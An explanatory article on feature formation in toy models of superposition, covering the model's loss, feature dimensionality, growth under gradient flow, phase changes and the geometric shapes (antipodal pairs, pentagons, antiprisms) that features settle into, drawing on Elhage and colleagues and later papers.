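# How features form during training in toy models of superposition, and what this predicts for language models

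## The toy model and how its features are measured

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on artificial data to see how it stores information. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, commonly work from the assumption that each property of the input that a network represents has its own direction in this space. They call these properties features. In a language model, a feature might be that the text is in French, or that a word refers to a particular famous person. Superposition means that a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

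*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the model mainly to show that superposition can happen in a trained network. Most of the paper concerns networks at the end of training, but a short section near the middle looks at training itself and is an early source on how features form, step by step, in this model.

That process is hard to follow in a real network because nobody has a list of the network's features. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues offer three candidates and prefer one only tentatively. Single neurons are a poor guide because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers estimate the feature directions from the activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions at a time.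 However, they have no list of the true features to check their estimates against.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained sparse autoencoders with room for all 3,200. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found only 3 of the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions on data where features all fired at the same constant rate. In a language model, the true directions are unknown, so a researcher could measure the variance explained but could not directly measure how many directions were recovered.

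Tracking features during training adds another ambiguity. If a feature seems to appear between two points in training, the network may have changed, or only the estimate of its features may have. The toy model avoids this problem because the researcher defines the features in the data. Each feature therefore keeps its identity throughout training, and the researcher can read its direction directly from the weights. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalize to real networks.

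### The data, the network and the loss

Each training example is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S, the probability that the feature is active, is often more convenient to use. In the basic version, all features have the same p and are active independently. The set-up reflects three things that Elhage and colleagues believe about real features: most are absent most of the time, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and note that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

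The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and b holds one adjustable offset (a bias) per feature. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training adjusts W and b by small steps to reduce the loss, a squared error in which each feature counts according to its importance I_i:

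L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Everything about a feature's place in the network is in one column of W. Writing out the first equation gives h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n, so the column W_i is the direction in which feature i pushes the hidden vector when it is active. Because the network uses the same W for reading out as for writing in, there is no second candidate for "the direction of feature i". Writing out the second equation shows what comes back:

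x′_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, the feature's own value scaled by the squared length of its column. The sum is interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to the dot product of its column with column i. When feature i is absent, the ReLU removes negative interference. The bias can output the average value (p/2 with this data) of a feature that the network has dropped. For a feature whose column overlaps with others, a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference.

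Superposition in the toy model depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU, and it always learned the m most important features and discarded the rest, however sparse the features were.

A case with two features and one hidden dimension shows why. Take W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The two features then form an antipodal pair, stored in opposite directions along one line. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the output is (0.7, 0), which is correct. If only feature 2 is active, with the same value, then h = −0.7 and the output is (0, 0.7), also correct. If both are active at 0.7, they cancel, so h = 0 and the output is (0, 0). For features that are either on or off, each on with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate that the share of each feature's variance lost is p/(1 − p). This is about 5% when p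 = 0.05 and shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer. A readout without the ReLU can explain at most half the variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of differing importance. With dense data, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

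None of these pictures depends on which way up the hidden space is. Take any rotation or reflection O and replace W by OW. Then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, because OᵀO is the identity, and since the output depends on W only through WᵀW, the new network behaves identically on every input. So the individual entries of W mean nothing by themselves. The lengths of the columns and the angles between them are what count, and anyone comparing two trained networks by eye has to turn one of them to match the other first. (This holds because the hidden layer has no ReLU of its own. Adding one there would single out the axes, and Elhage and colleagues found that features then tend to line up with individual neurons.)

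Rotation is also why a neuron that responds to two features is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, one along each neuron's axis. Rotating the pair by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Superposition depends on the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

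### Two readings for each feature

The simplest measure of a feature is the squared length of its column, ‖W_i‖², which is the factor by which the network scales the feature. A value near 1 therefore means that the network represents the feature, and a value near 0 means that it does not. Values somewhat above 1 are common in crowded arrangements, where longer columns compensate for what a negative bias subtracts.

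In practice, column length works well as a yes-or-no measure of whether the network represents a feature, at least when all features are alike. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features with identical statistics and equal importance, so nothing in the data favoured one feature over another. About 50 features were active at a time. In narrow networks, the column lengths fell into two clear groups, one near zero and one of order 1, with nearly equal lengths within each group.

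Length alone leaves open whether a feature has its dimension to itself. For that, Elhage and colleagues define the feature's dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the column W_i rescaled to length 1. Each term of the sum measures how far column W_j extends along the direction of feature i. The j = i term is ‖W_i‖², so if feature i overlaps with no other feature, the numerator and denominator are equal and D_i = 1. Each feature that overlaps with it increases the denominator and lowers D_i. One can read D_i as the fraction of a hidden dimension that feature i has to itself.

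When all columns have length 1, the formula reduces to one divided by the sum of the squared dot products, which is easy to compute by hand.

| Arrangement | Features in dimensions | Dot products with the other columns | Sum of squares, own term included | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 in 1 | all 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2, twice | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
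| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |

The pentagon's dot products are the cosines of 72° and 144°, the angles between one corner and its near and far neighbours. For any regular polygon with k corners (k at least 3), the sum is k/2, so D_i = 2/k. A square therefore gives 1/2, the same as an antipodal pair, because it consists of two antipodal pairs at right angles.

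Each D_i in the table, multiplied by the number of features, gives the number of dimensions: three times 2/3 is 2, and four times 3/4 is 3. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same quantity under the name capacity. The paper defines it as ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)², which is D_i with the numerator and denominator multiplied by ‖W_i‖², and sets it to 0 for a column of zeros. It proves that the total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions. A feature can therefore gain capacity only if some is unused or other features lose some.

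They also interpret a feature's dimensionality, D_i, as the squared correlation between the feature's true value and the network's reconstruction of it before the bias and the ReLU. A feature in an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2 because a linear readout can explain at most half of its variance. With the ReLU in place and rare features, the network recovers nearly all of it. Dimensionality describes geometry, so a low value need not mean that the feature is stored badly.

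The hat on W_i in the formula affects the result whenever the column's length is not 1. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a replication by an independent researcher, leaves it out and puts W_i itself in the denominator. Bal considers three features in two dimensions, two of them dedicated and the third with the negligible column (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), and warns that D_i comes out as 1 for the third feature even though the network has effectively dropped it. With the original formula, the numerator is about 2 × 10⁻¹² and the denominator is about 1, so D_i is practically zero, as it should be for a dropped feature.

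The same slip affects one of Bal's findings. With 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, he measured D_i ≈ 0.08 and a mean squared length of about 1.40, and he describes this as a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". Multiplying D_i by the squared length converts it to the original formula and gives roughly 0.11. An even split of 20 dimensions among 160 features would give 0.125, so this looks like ordinary superposition, packed close to the limit.

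His advice to check the length alongside the dimensionality is still good, but for a different reason. D_i does not change if every column shrinks by the same factor. If a pentagon is scaled down a thousandfold, each corner still has D_i = 2/5, but the squared lengths drop by a factor of a million and the network outputs almost nothing. Early in training, when all the columns are short, a feature can therefore have a fairly high D_i before the network usefully represents it.

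### Two meanings of "phase change"

Writing on toy models uses "phase change" and "phase transition" for two different events, so it is easy to misapply a result about one to the other.

In one usage, the change is in the best solution as a researcher varies the data or the size of the network. The pair of on-or-off features from Shi and colleagues is about the smallest example. If the network stores one feature perfectly and outputs zero for the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, the error is 2p². The two errors are equal at p = 1/2, and the pair is better for rarer features. If the bias outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, the crossing moves to p = 1/3. Both error curves are smooth, but the best achievable error has a kink where they cross because a different solution becomes the better one.

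Elhage and colleagues mapped this for their own model, with two features in one dimension. They varied the density of both features and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first, training ten networks at each setting. The map has sharp borders between regions where the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features as an antipodal pair. These borders roughly match the ones they calculated from the loss of each option. In physics, a switch of this kind between two competing states is called a first-order transition.

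The switch need not be sharp. As Guo and colleagues widened their network of 10,000 features, the fraction of features it represented rose smoothly until it reached 1 at a critical width. They call this a continuous phase transition because the fraction does not jump at the critical width, but its rate of increase changes abruptly there.

Each point on such a map is meant to represent a separate network at the end of its training, so the map doesn't show how features change over time. Bal found that stopping training too early can make the map wrong. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, features don't need to share dimensions, yet after 1,500 steps his first sweep classed about 8% of features as superposed at 95% sparsity and about 82% at 99%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few examples, so their columns take longer to settle. The exact percentages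 depend on his variant of the formula, but the overlap disappeared with more training, so other maps could also overstate superposition if training stopped too early. Shi and colleagues make the related point that the maps show the solution training reached, which may not be the best possible one.

In the other usage, the data and the network stay fixed, and the weights change abruptly during a single training run. Elhage and colleagues saw features jump from one dimensionality to another while the loss dropped. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call these events dynamical transitions and report that the loss typically plateaus and then falls suddenly. (The "Bayesian" transitions in their title are a third kind, and concern the number of training examples.) *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reruns the model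 with six features, two hidden dimensions and a sparsity of 0.999. In a run of 20,000 steps, the main transition came at around step 250.

Either event can happen without the other. A jump during training needs no change in sparsity or importance. A border on the map marks where one arrangement becomes better than another, but a network in training may not move from the worse one to the better. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the weights, has trouble moving between arrangements with different geometry and often leaves a network stuck in one that is not the best. To get clean results in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

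Detecting a jump requires the weights from before and after it. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one step of training, and in the toy model two checkpoints are enough to show how every column has changed. Researchers who compare checkpoints of a language model try to find out which features appeared, changed or vanished between them, without knowing in advance what the features are. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for instance, compares checkpoints of the open language model Pythia-1B from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. It uses crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints.

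## How a single feature gains a direction

At the start of training, every column of W is short and points in a random direction. By the end, some columns have a length near 1 and others may have shrunk to almost 0. Two forces determine how each column changes, and they are easiest to see in a network without the ReLU.

### Feature benefit and interference

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer learns. Elhage and colleagues adapted their analysis to the toy model by removing the ReLU and drawing the features from a Gaussian distribution. The loss then takes this form:

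L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit. It shrinks as each column's squared length approaches 1, so representing a feature reduces this part of the loss. The second sum is interference, which adds to the loss whenever two columns are not at right angles.

Gradient descent changes W_i in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If every importance is 1, that direction is

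(1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) W_j

The first term points along W_i, so feature benefit can lengthen a short column but can't turn it. A feature's initial direction therefore comes from the random starting weights, and only interference changes it afterwards. In the linear network, interference pushes two columns towards a right angle, so columns less than 90° apart move away from each other and columns more than 90° apart move closer. Saxe and colleagues describe the same two effects, feature benefit and interference, as cooperation and competition. Their network has separate weights into and out of the hidden layer. The two sets of weights for one input-output pattern strengthen each other, while the weights for different patterns repel.

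This loss explains why the linear network never uses superposition. Suppose two features with importances 1 and I (at most 1) share one hidden dimension, with weights a and b. The loss above becomes

1 + I − (a² + I b²)(2 − a² − b²)

For any fixed total a² + b² below 2, the loss is lowest when the more important feature gets all of it. If I = 1, every split is equally good, so sharing is still no better than dropping one feature. Saxe and colleagues show more generally that, with m hidden units, training has many resting points, but only the one that keeps the m strongest patterns is stable.

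The ReLU makes the competition one-sided. To show this, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. A particular set of k active features occurs with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so if features are rare enough, most inputs contain either none or one. (This requires np to be small as well as p. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, p is tiny but inputs with one active feature hardly ever occur.) Inputs with no active feature only penalize positive biases. When feature i alone is active, the error is

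I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU((W_i·W_j) x_i + b_j)²

Suppose two features have importance 1 and zero bias, and feature 1 is active at 0.7 while feature 2 is absent. If their columns have a dot product of −0.5, the ReLU for feature 2 receives −0.35 and returns 0, which is correct. The linear network would output −0.35, which would add 0.1225 to the loss. If the dot product is +0.5, the ReLU receives and returns +0.35, which also adds 0.1225 to the loss.

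Negative interference therefore adds no loss when only one feature is active. Two columns still repel each other when they are less than 90° apart, but not beyond that angle, so they can end up pointing in opposite directions. When both features are active, negative interference does add loss, because each feature subtracts from the other's signal.

### The growth of an isolated feature

The growth law below is an original calculation modelled on Saxe and colleagues' method, and the times that follow from it are not experimental results. Take a feature whose column overlaps with no other, fix its bias at zero, and write u for ‖W_i‖². The network outputs ux when the true value is x, so the error is (1 − u)x. The average of x² is λ = p/3, because the feature is active with probability p and the mean square of a uniform value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Take the loss to be ½λ(1 − u)², where the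 half only sets the unit of time. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps,

dW_i/dt = 2λ(1 − u)W_i

du/dt = 2W_i · dW_i/dt = 4λu(1 − u)

The factor u makes growth slow while the column is short. The network uses the column once to write the feature in and again to read it out, so lengthening a very short column hardly improves the output. The factor 1 − u slows growth again as the column nears full strength. Starting from u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

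u(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − u₀)/u₀) e^(−4λt))

It reaches half strength at time ln((1 − u₀)/u₀) / (4λ). For u₀ = 0.001, that is about 52 time units at p = 0.1 and 518 at p = 0.01.

| Strength u | Time at p = 0.1 | Time at p = 0.01 | Loss left, as a share of the loss at u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 | 173 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 35 | 353 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 518 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 68 | 683 | 1% |

One time unit is 1/(learning rate) training steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two features reach half strength after about 5,200 and 52,000 steps. These times may not hold for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update.

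The first row of the table shows that by time 17, the denser feature has grown tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but its loss has fallen by only about 2%. The feature grows exponentially throughout the flat start of the loss curve, so someone watching only the loss would barely notice the growth.

Density affects the timing far more than the size of the starting weights does. A feature ten times rarer takes ten times as long, while making u₀ a thousand times smaller only doubles the time, from 52 to 104 units at p = 0.1. Importance multiplies λ, so it speeds growth in the same proportion as density. If nothing else interfered, frequent and important features would form first.

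Saxe and colleagues' equation has the same form, τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), where s is the strength of the pattern and τ sets the time scale. Its factor is 2 rather than 4 because the reading and writing weights are separate and each receives only its own part of the gradient. The learning time is inversely proportional to s. In simulations with 32 input patterns, the curve reasonably matched both a linear network starting from small random weights and a network with a tanh nonlinearity, though competition between patterns meant that learning happened later than the formula predicts. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

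The flat start depends on which weights are trained. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies a related model in which a student matrix learns to copy a teacher. Without superposition, when the embedding W is the identity, each feature's strength follows a linear equation, so a feature that starts near zero grows fastest at the beginning and then slows down. The toy model produces an S-curve because the feature's strength is a product of two weights that grow together.

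If a trainable bias always stays at its best value, the growth law still holds with the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, in place of p/3. The times to half strength change only slightly, to 56 and 522. A negative bias can stop the column from growing. If u is smaller than −b, the ReLU returns zero for every x between 0 and 1, so the gradient that would lengthen the column is zero.

This could keep a neglected feature from recovering. Guo and colleagues found that features left out by their trained networks typically had negative biases, although a small positive bias would have been slightly better. They explain that once the bias is negative, the output and the gradient on the bias are both zero. By the same reasoning, feature benefit is zero too, so the feature could start growing again only if interference from other features raised the ReLU's input above zero.

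### Ignored, shared or dedicated

An isolated feature with zero bias always reaches full strength if training lasts long enough. When a network has more features than dimensions, a feature may end up with no direction, share a dimension with other features, or have a dimension to itself. The smallest case is again two features in one dimension, with importances 1 and I (at most 1), but the model now has a ReLU and the feature values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

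If the network gives the first feature the whole dimension, its best output for the second is the average value, p/2. The cost is the second feature's variance times its importance:

I(p/3 − p²/4)

If it stores them as an antipodal pair with zero bias, errors occur only when both are active, which has probability p². Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the cost is

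p²(1 + I)/6

Sharing gives a lower loss than ignoring the second feature when p < 4I/(5I + 2). For two equally important features, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.44 when the second feature is half as important and to 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. Optimizing the pair's lengths and biases could only lower the loss from sharing, so sharing is better at least up to these densities. The difference is large well below the threshold. With equal importance and p = 0.05, the loss from ignoring a feature is about 19 times the loss from sharing.

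These thresholds fit the shape of the map that Elhage and colleagues published. When the second feature is more important, the roles swap and the threshold becomes 4/(2I + 5). The region where sharing is best is therefore a wedge that widens as features become rarer, with its tip at equal importance and p near 0.57. On the published map, the regions for ignored, dedicated and shared features also meet at a triple point. The border looks blurry there, and Tom McGrath offered an explanation in a comment published with the paper. He solved the expected loss exactly for a version without biases and found that the best weights can shift continuously from one arrangement towards another as sparsity changes.

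McGrath also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues hadn't considered. When features are dense and both matter, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so that the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for both. He calls this the "confused feature" regime. With equal importance, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for ignoring one feature when a bias is available. It therefore has a lower loss than the simple antipodal pair above the same density, 4/7.

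Training doesn't always reach the better arrangement, because both can be local minima. Suppose the two features are equally important and rare, with biases fixed at zero. If their weights start with opposite signs, inputs with only one active feature cause no interference, and each feature grows almost as if it were alone. If the weights start with the same sign, every output before the ReLU is positive, so the ReLU does nothing and the network behaves like a linear one. Small steps then lead to the confused arrangement, which is a local minimum even at densities where the opposite-sign pair has a much lower loss. In one dimension, a weight can change sign only by passing through zero. Trainable biases and extra dimensions may provide another route, so the full model need not get stuck this way. However, McGrath reported that near a border, training can reach the best solution from far fewer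 starting points than a worse one.

A feature can also get its own dimension because other features share one. Elhage and colleagues examined three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third. The network can drop the third feature, drop one of the other two, pair the third with one of them in a single dimension, or pair the first two and leave the third its own dimension. They again found abrupt switches between strategies.

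High importance doesn't guarantee a feature its own dimension. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the same model with six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions. Training doesn't always find the best solution, so sharing may not have been optimal in the three-dimensional case.

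### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis and colleagues derive a cleaner rule in a different toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squared features instead of rebuilding the features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. What matters is their kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. With v_i as the weight of feature i in the correct answer, the expected loss is

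(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

The same two forces act as before, but kurtosis now sets the balance between them. At k = 3, the value for a Gaussian, both sums have weight 2 and the loss has the same form as in the linear network, where sharing dimensions never helps. Below 3, interference weighs more heavily, and each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

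When k is above 3, each extra fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the last, so the best solution spreads the space across features until their marginal gains are equal. A feature gets a full dimension if v_i is above a cut-off that depends on how much space is available, and nothing if v_i is below 2/(k − 1) times that cut-off. When k is below 3, each extra fraction helps more than the last, so the best solution concentrates the space on a few features.

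For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −a and a, the kurtosis is 9/(5p). Sharing becomes possible below p = 0.6. At p = 0.1, features with as little as 12% of the cut-off importance get a share, and at p = 0.01, about 1% is enough. The threshold of 0.6 is close to the 4/7 found above, but this is weak evidence that the rule carries over, because the task and the feature values differ. Shi and colleagues also warn against applying the threshold to another model without checking the loss and how the features are centred. The threshold also applies only to the best solution, not to the course of training.

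### How width decides who is left out

In the large networks of Guo and colleagues, whether a feature is ignored or represented depends on the width m. An ignored feature adds its variance to the loss, as in the two-feature case. They start with m features, each in its own dimension, and add one more in the direction opposite an existing one. This removes loss of order p and adds error of order p², so when features are rare, representing only m of them is never optimal.

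But each additional feature adds interference for all the others. When Ē = np features are active on average, Guo and colleagues predict that a network represents every feature only above a critical width that grows as Ē log(n/Ē). For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, this expression is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor of order one. In their approximation, the critical width is twice the estimate from comparing a single feature's own loss when it is represented with its loss when it is ignored, because representing the last feature also increases the error on the others. Their experiments agreed with the predicted scaling.

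Guo and colleagues obtained these results from the converged weights after 30,000 steps. Their features are statistically identical, so the starting weights or the randomness of training must determine which ones a narrow network leaves out. The growth law suggests how the starting weights could do this. At p = 0.1, an isolated feature that starts with twice the squared length of another reaches half strength about 5 time units earlier, so it could take up space first.

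*Spectral Superposition* (2026) connects end states to training more directly, by analysing how gradient flow redistributes the columns among the directions of the hidden space. It argues that the stable resting points are tight frames that use all the available capacity. A tight frame is a set of columns spread so evenly that no direction in its part of the space is favoured. Examples are a pair of opposite columns in one dimension and a regular pentagon of columns in two.

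## How features rearrange into geometric shapes

If every feature is equally frequent and equally important, nothing in the data favours one arrangement over another, so any regular pattern in the trained weights must come from the loss and how training reduces it. Elhage and colleagues studied this case with 400 features in 30 hidden dimensions, varying only the sparsity.

### Where equal features end up

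The sum of the squared column lengths gives a rough count of the represented features. Dividing 30 by this count gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. This average falls as features get rarer and the network represents more of them, but it levels off at 1 and again at 1/2, where it stays over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, the network represents about 60 features, and they form antipodal pairs.

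Elhage and colleagues found that the total number of features makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, and that doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features the model represents.

The dimensionalities of individual features cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with ignored features at 0. The first four values correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs and pentagons. The value 3/8 corresponds to the square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions and looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45°. Elhage and colleagues say this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and think there is a good chance it is at least partly specific to the toy model.

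### Why these shapes

Part of the explanation comes from the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how mutually repelling electric charges spread out on a sphere. Suppose every represented feature has a column of length 1, all biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. Feature benefit is then constant, and the only remaining loss comes from pairs of columns less than 90° apart. To minimize this loss, training has to place the columns, as points on a sphere, so that they crowd each other as little as possible.

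Unlike the repulsion between real charges, the repulsion between features stops at 90°. A standard result in geometry is that at most 2m directions in m dimensions can all be at least 90° apart, and that 2m directions fit only as m antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. With 30 dimensions, at most 60 features can avoid positive interference altogether, which is probably why the average stays at 1/2 for so long. The clusters at 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 all come from shapes that have one more corner than they have dimensions and whose corners are all at least 90° apart. Pentagons and square antiprisms pack features more tightly, but this creates some positive interference that a negative bias has to remove.

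Larger arrangements also tend to split into smaller ones that occupy separate subspaces at right angles, a combination called a tegum product. Five charges on an ordinary sphere, for example, settle into a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the equator and one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, as one would expect from a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair along a separate line. They found no cluster at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if five features shared the three dimensions equally.

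| Shape in three dimensions | Separate parts | Equal share per feature | Actual dimensionalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular bipyramid | triangle and pair | 3/5 | 2/3 (three features), 1/2 (two) |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | pentagon and pair | 3/7 | 2/5 (five features), 1/2 (two) |
| Octahedron | three pairs | 1/2 | 1/2 (all six) |

The 90° rule accounts for some of this splitting. Five directions in three dimensions can all stay at least 90° apart only as a triangle and a pair, or as two pairs and a dedicated direction. Elhage and colleagues suggest that splitting also limits how many features can interfere with each other at once, because features in separate subspaces never interfere. With 400 features and p = 0.01, four features are active on average, but both members of a given antipodal pair are active in only one in 10,000 inputs.

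Different shapes can give features the same dimensionality. A cube and a suitably proportioned square antiprism both give each of their eight features a dimensionality of 3/8. With zero biases and one active feature, this antiprism has the lower loss, because the squares of each corner's positive dot products with the other corners add up to 0.26, compared with 0.33 for the cube.

These shapes depend on a loss that penalizes false activations. The forum post *alternative models of superposition*, which its authors describe as about 30 hours of work and not a confident result, instead used a loss that counts only errors on active features. The network then represented dozens of features in two dimensions. This is possible under the repulsion argument because an active feature's interference with absent features no longer adds to the loss, so nothing pushes the columns apart.

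### Jumps between dimensionalities

Elhage and colleagues trained a network on the same kind of equal features and plotted each feature's dimensionality during training. All the features ended up in antipodal pairs, which gave each a dimensionality of 1/2, but they didn't approach that value smoothly. Some features jumped from one value to another, and some swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

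The limit on total capacity helps to explain the swaps, since in a full network one feature can gain capacity only if another loses it. But the features are interchangeable, so a swap alone would not change the training loss. The drops in training loss must come from a change in the set of shapes or in the lengths of the columns.

A small calculation shows how such a change can happen. It extends the growth law for an isolated feature and does not describe the published run. Take three features in a triangle in two dimensions and a fourth with a very short column. Keep the biases at zero and consider only inputs with one active feature. With λ again standing for the average of x², the fourth column changes as

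dW₄/dt = 2λ [W₄ − Σ_j ReLU(W₄·W_j) W_j]

where the sum runs over the three corners. If W₄ points midway between two corners, it is 60° from each, and the bracket equals W₄/2. The fourth feature then grows exponentially at half the rate of an isolated feature. If it starts elsewhere between the corners, interference turns it towards the middle of the gap. Only a column that points exactly at a corner fails to grow.

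While the fourth column is short, it has almost no effect on the loss or on the triangle. Once it is long enough, it pushes the other three columns aside. The four features can then settle into two antipodal pairs, the only arrangement of four directions in a plane that has no positive interference. The dimensionality of each of the original three features falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while that of the fourth rises from 0 to 1/2, so the total stays at 2.

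For a fifth feature, however, the bracket in the same equation is zero, because the two pairs exactly cancel the feature's growth whichever way its short column points. More generally, once antipodal pairs fill all m dimensions, a new feature has no first-order growth. This is consistent with a run that ended entirely in pairs, but trainable biases could change the result. Pentagons do form in two dimensions when features are rare enough, and they rely on negative biases.

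### Six correlated features

Elhage and colleagues created sets of correlated features by switching all the features in a set on or off together, while drawing their values independently. In small networks, correlated features ended up at right angles if there was enough room and side by side if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. This makes sense because interference between two active features distorts both, while features that never occur together can share a line without this distortion.

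*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a training run with six features, in two correlated sets of three, and three hidden dimensions. Training passed through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple geometric change.

At first the network learned a linear solution resembling principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. When features are rare, the component that combines all three features of a set equally has a variance of about 5p/6, while each component that separates them has p/12. A linear network learns components at rates proportional to their variance, so it should learn that a set is present about ten times faster than it learns to tell the set's members apart. The three columns of each set would then start out close together.

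The columns later split apart as the network moved to a better, nonlinear solution. Elhage and colleagues compare this to earlier work on hierarchical features, where networks first learned broad groups and then divided them. They also cite a theorem that two-layer networks start by learning a linear approximation, although their data don't quite satisfy its conditions.

By the end of the run, the features formed an octahedron. Each feature was at right angles to the other two in its set and opposite one feature from the other set. Features in the same set therefore don't interfere when they are active together, and interference occurs only when both sets are active. The octahedron can also be seen as a triangular antiprism, in which two triangles, one for each set, face each other with a twist of 60°.

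The runs took different paths at the stage that Elhage and colleagues label C. Some went directly to the antiprism arrangement, and in others the features formed antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the path depends on which geometry the network is closest to when the previous stage ends. The octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor, but they don't report how many runs reached it or took each path.

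The evidence for both observations is thin because each rests on one displayed run, and Elhage and colleagues describe their look at training as a brief detour. The jumps make them suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps. That would matter a great deal for language models, but neither run tests it.

### Eigenspaces and tight frames

*Spectral Superposition* describes the shapes more generally using the frame operator F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix that captures how the columns of W are spread across the hidden space. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the sum of the columns' squared components along v. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F scales without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue span an eigenspace.

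The paper's example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form a pair along the line perpendicular to it, which makes a triangular bipyramid again. F has eigenvalue 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's line. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the features in each group. Reordering the features doesn't change F, so we can use it to find the two groups even when a table of dot products looks disordered.

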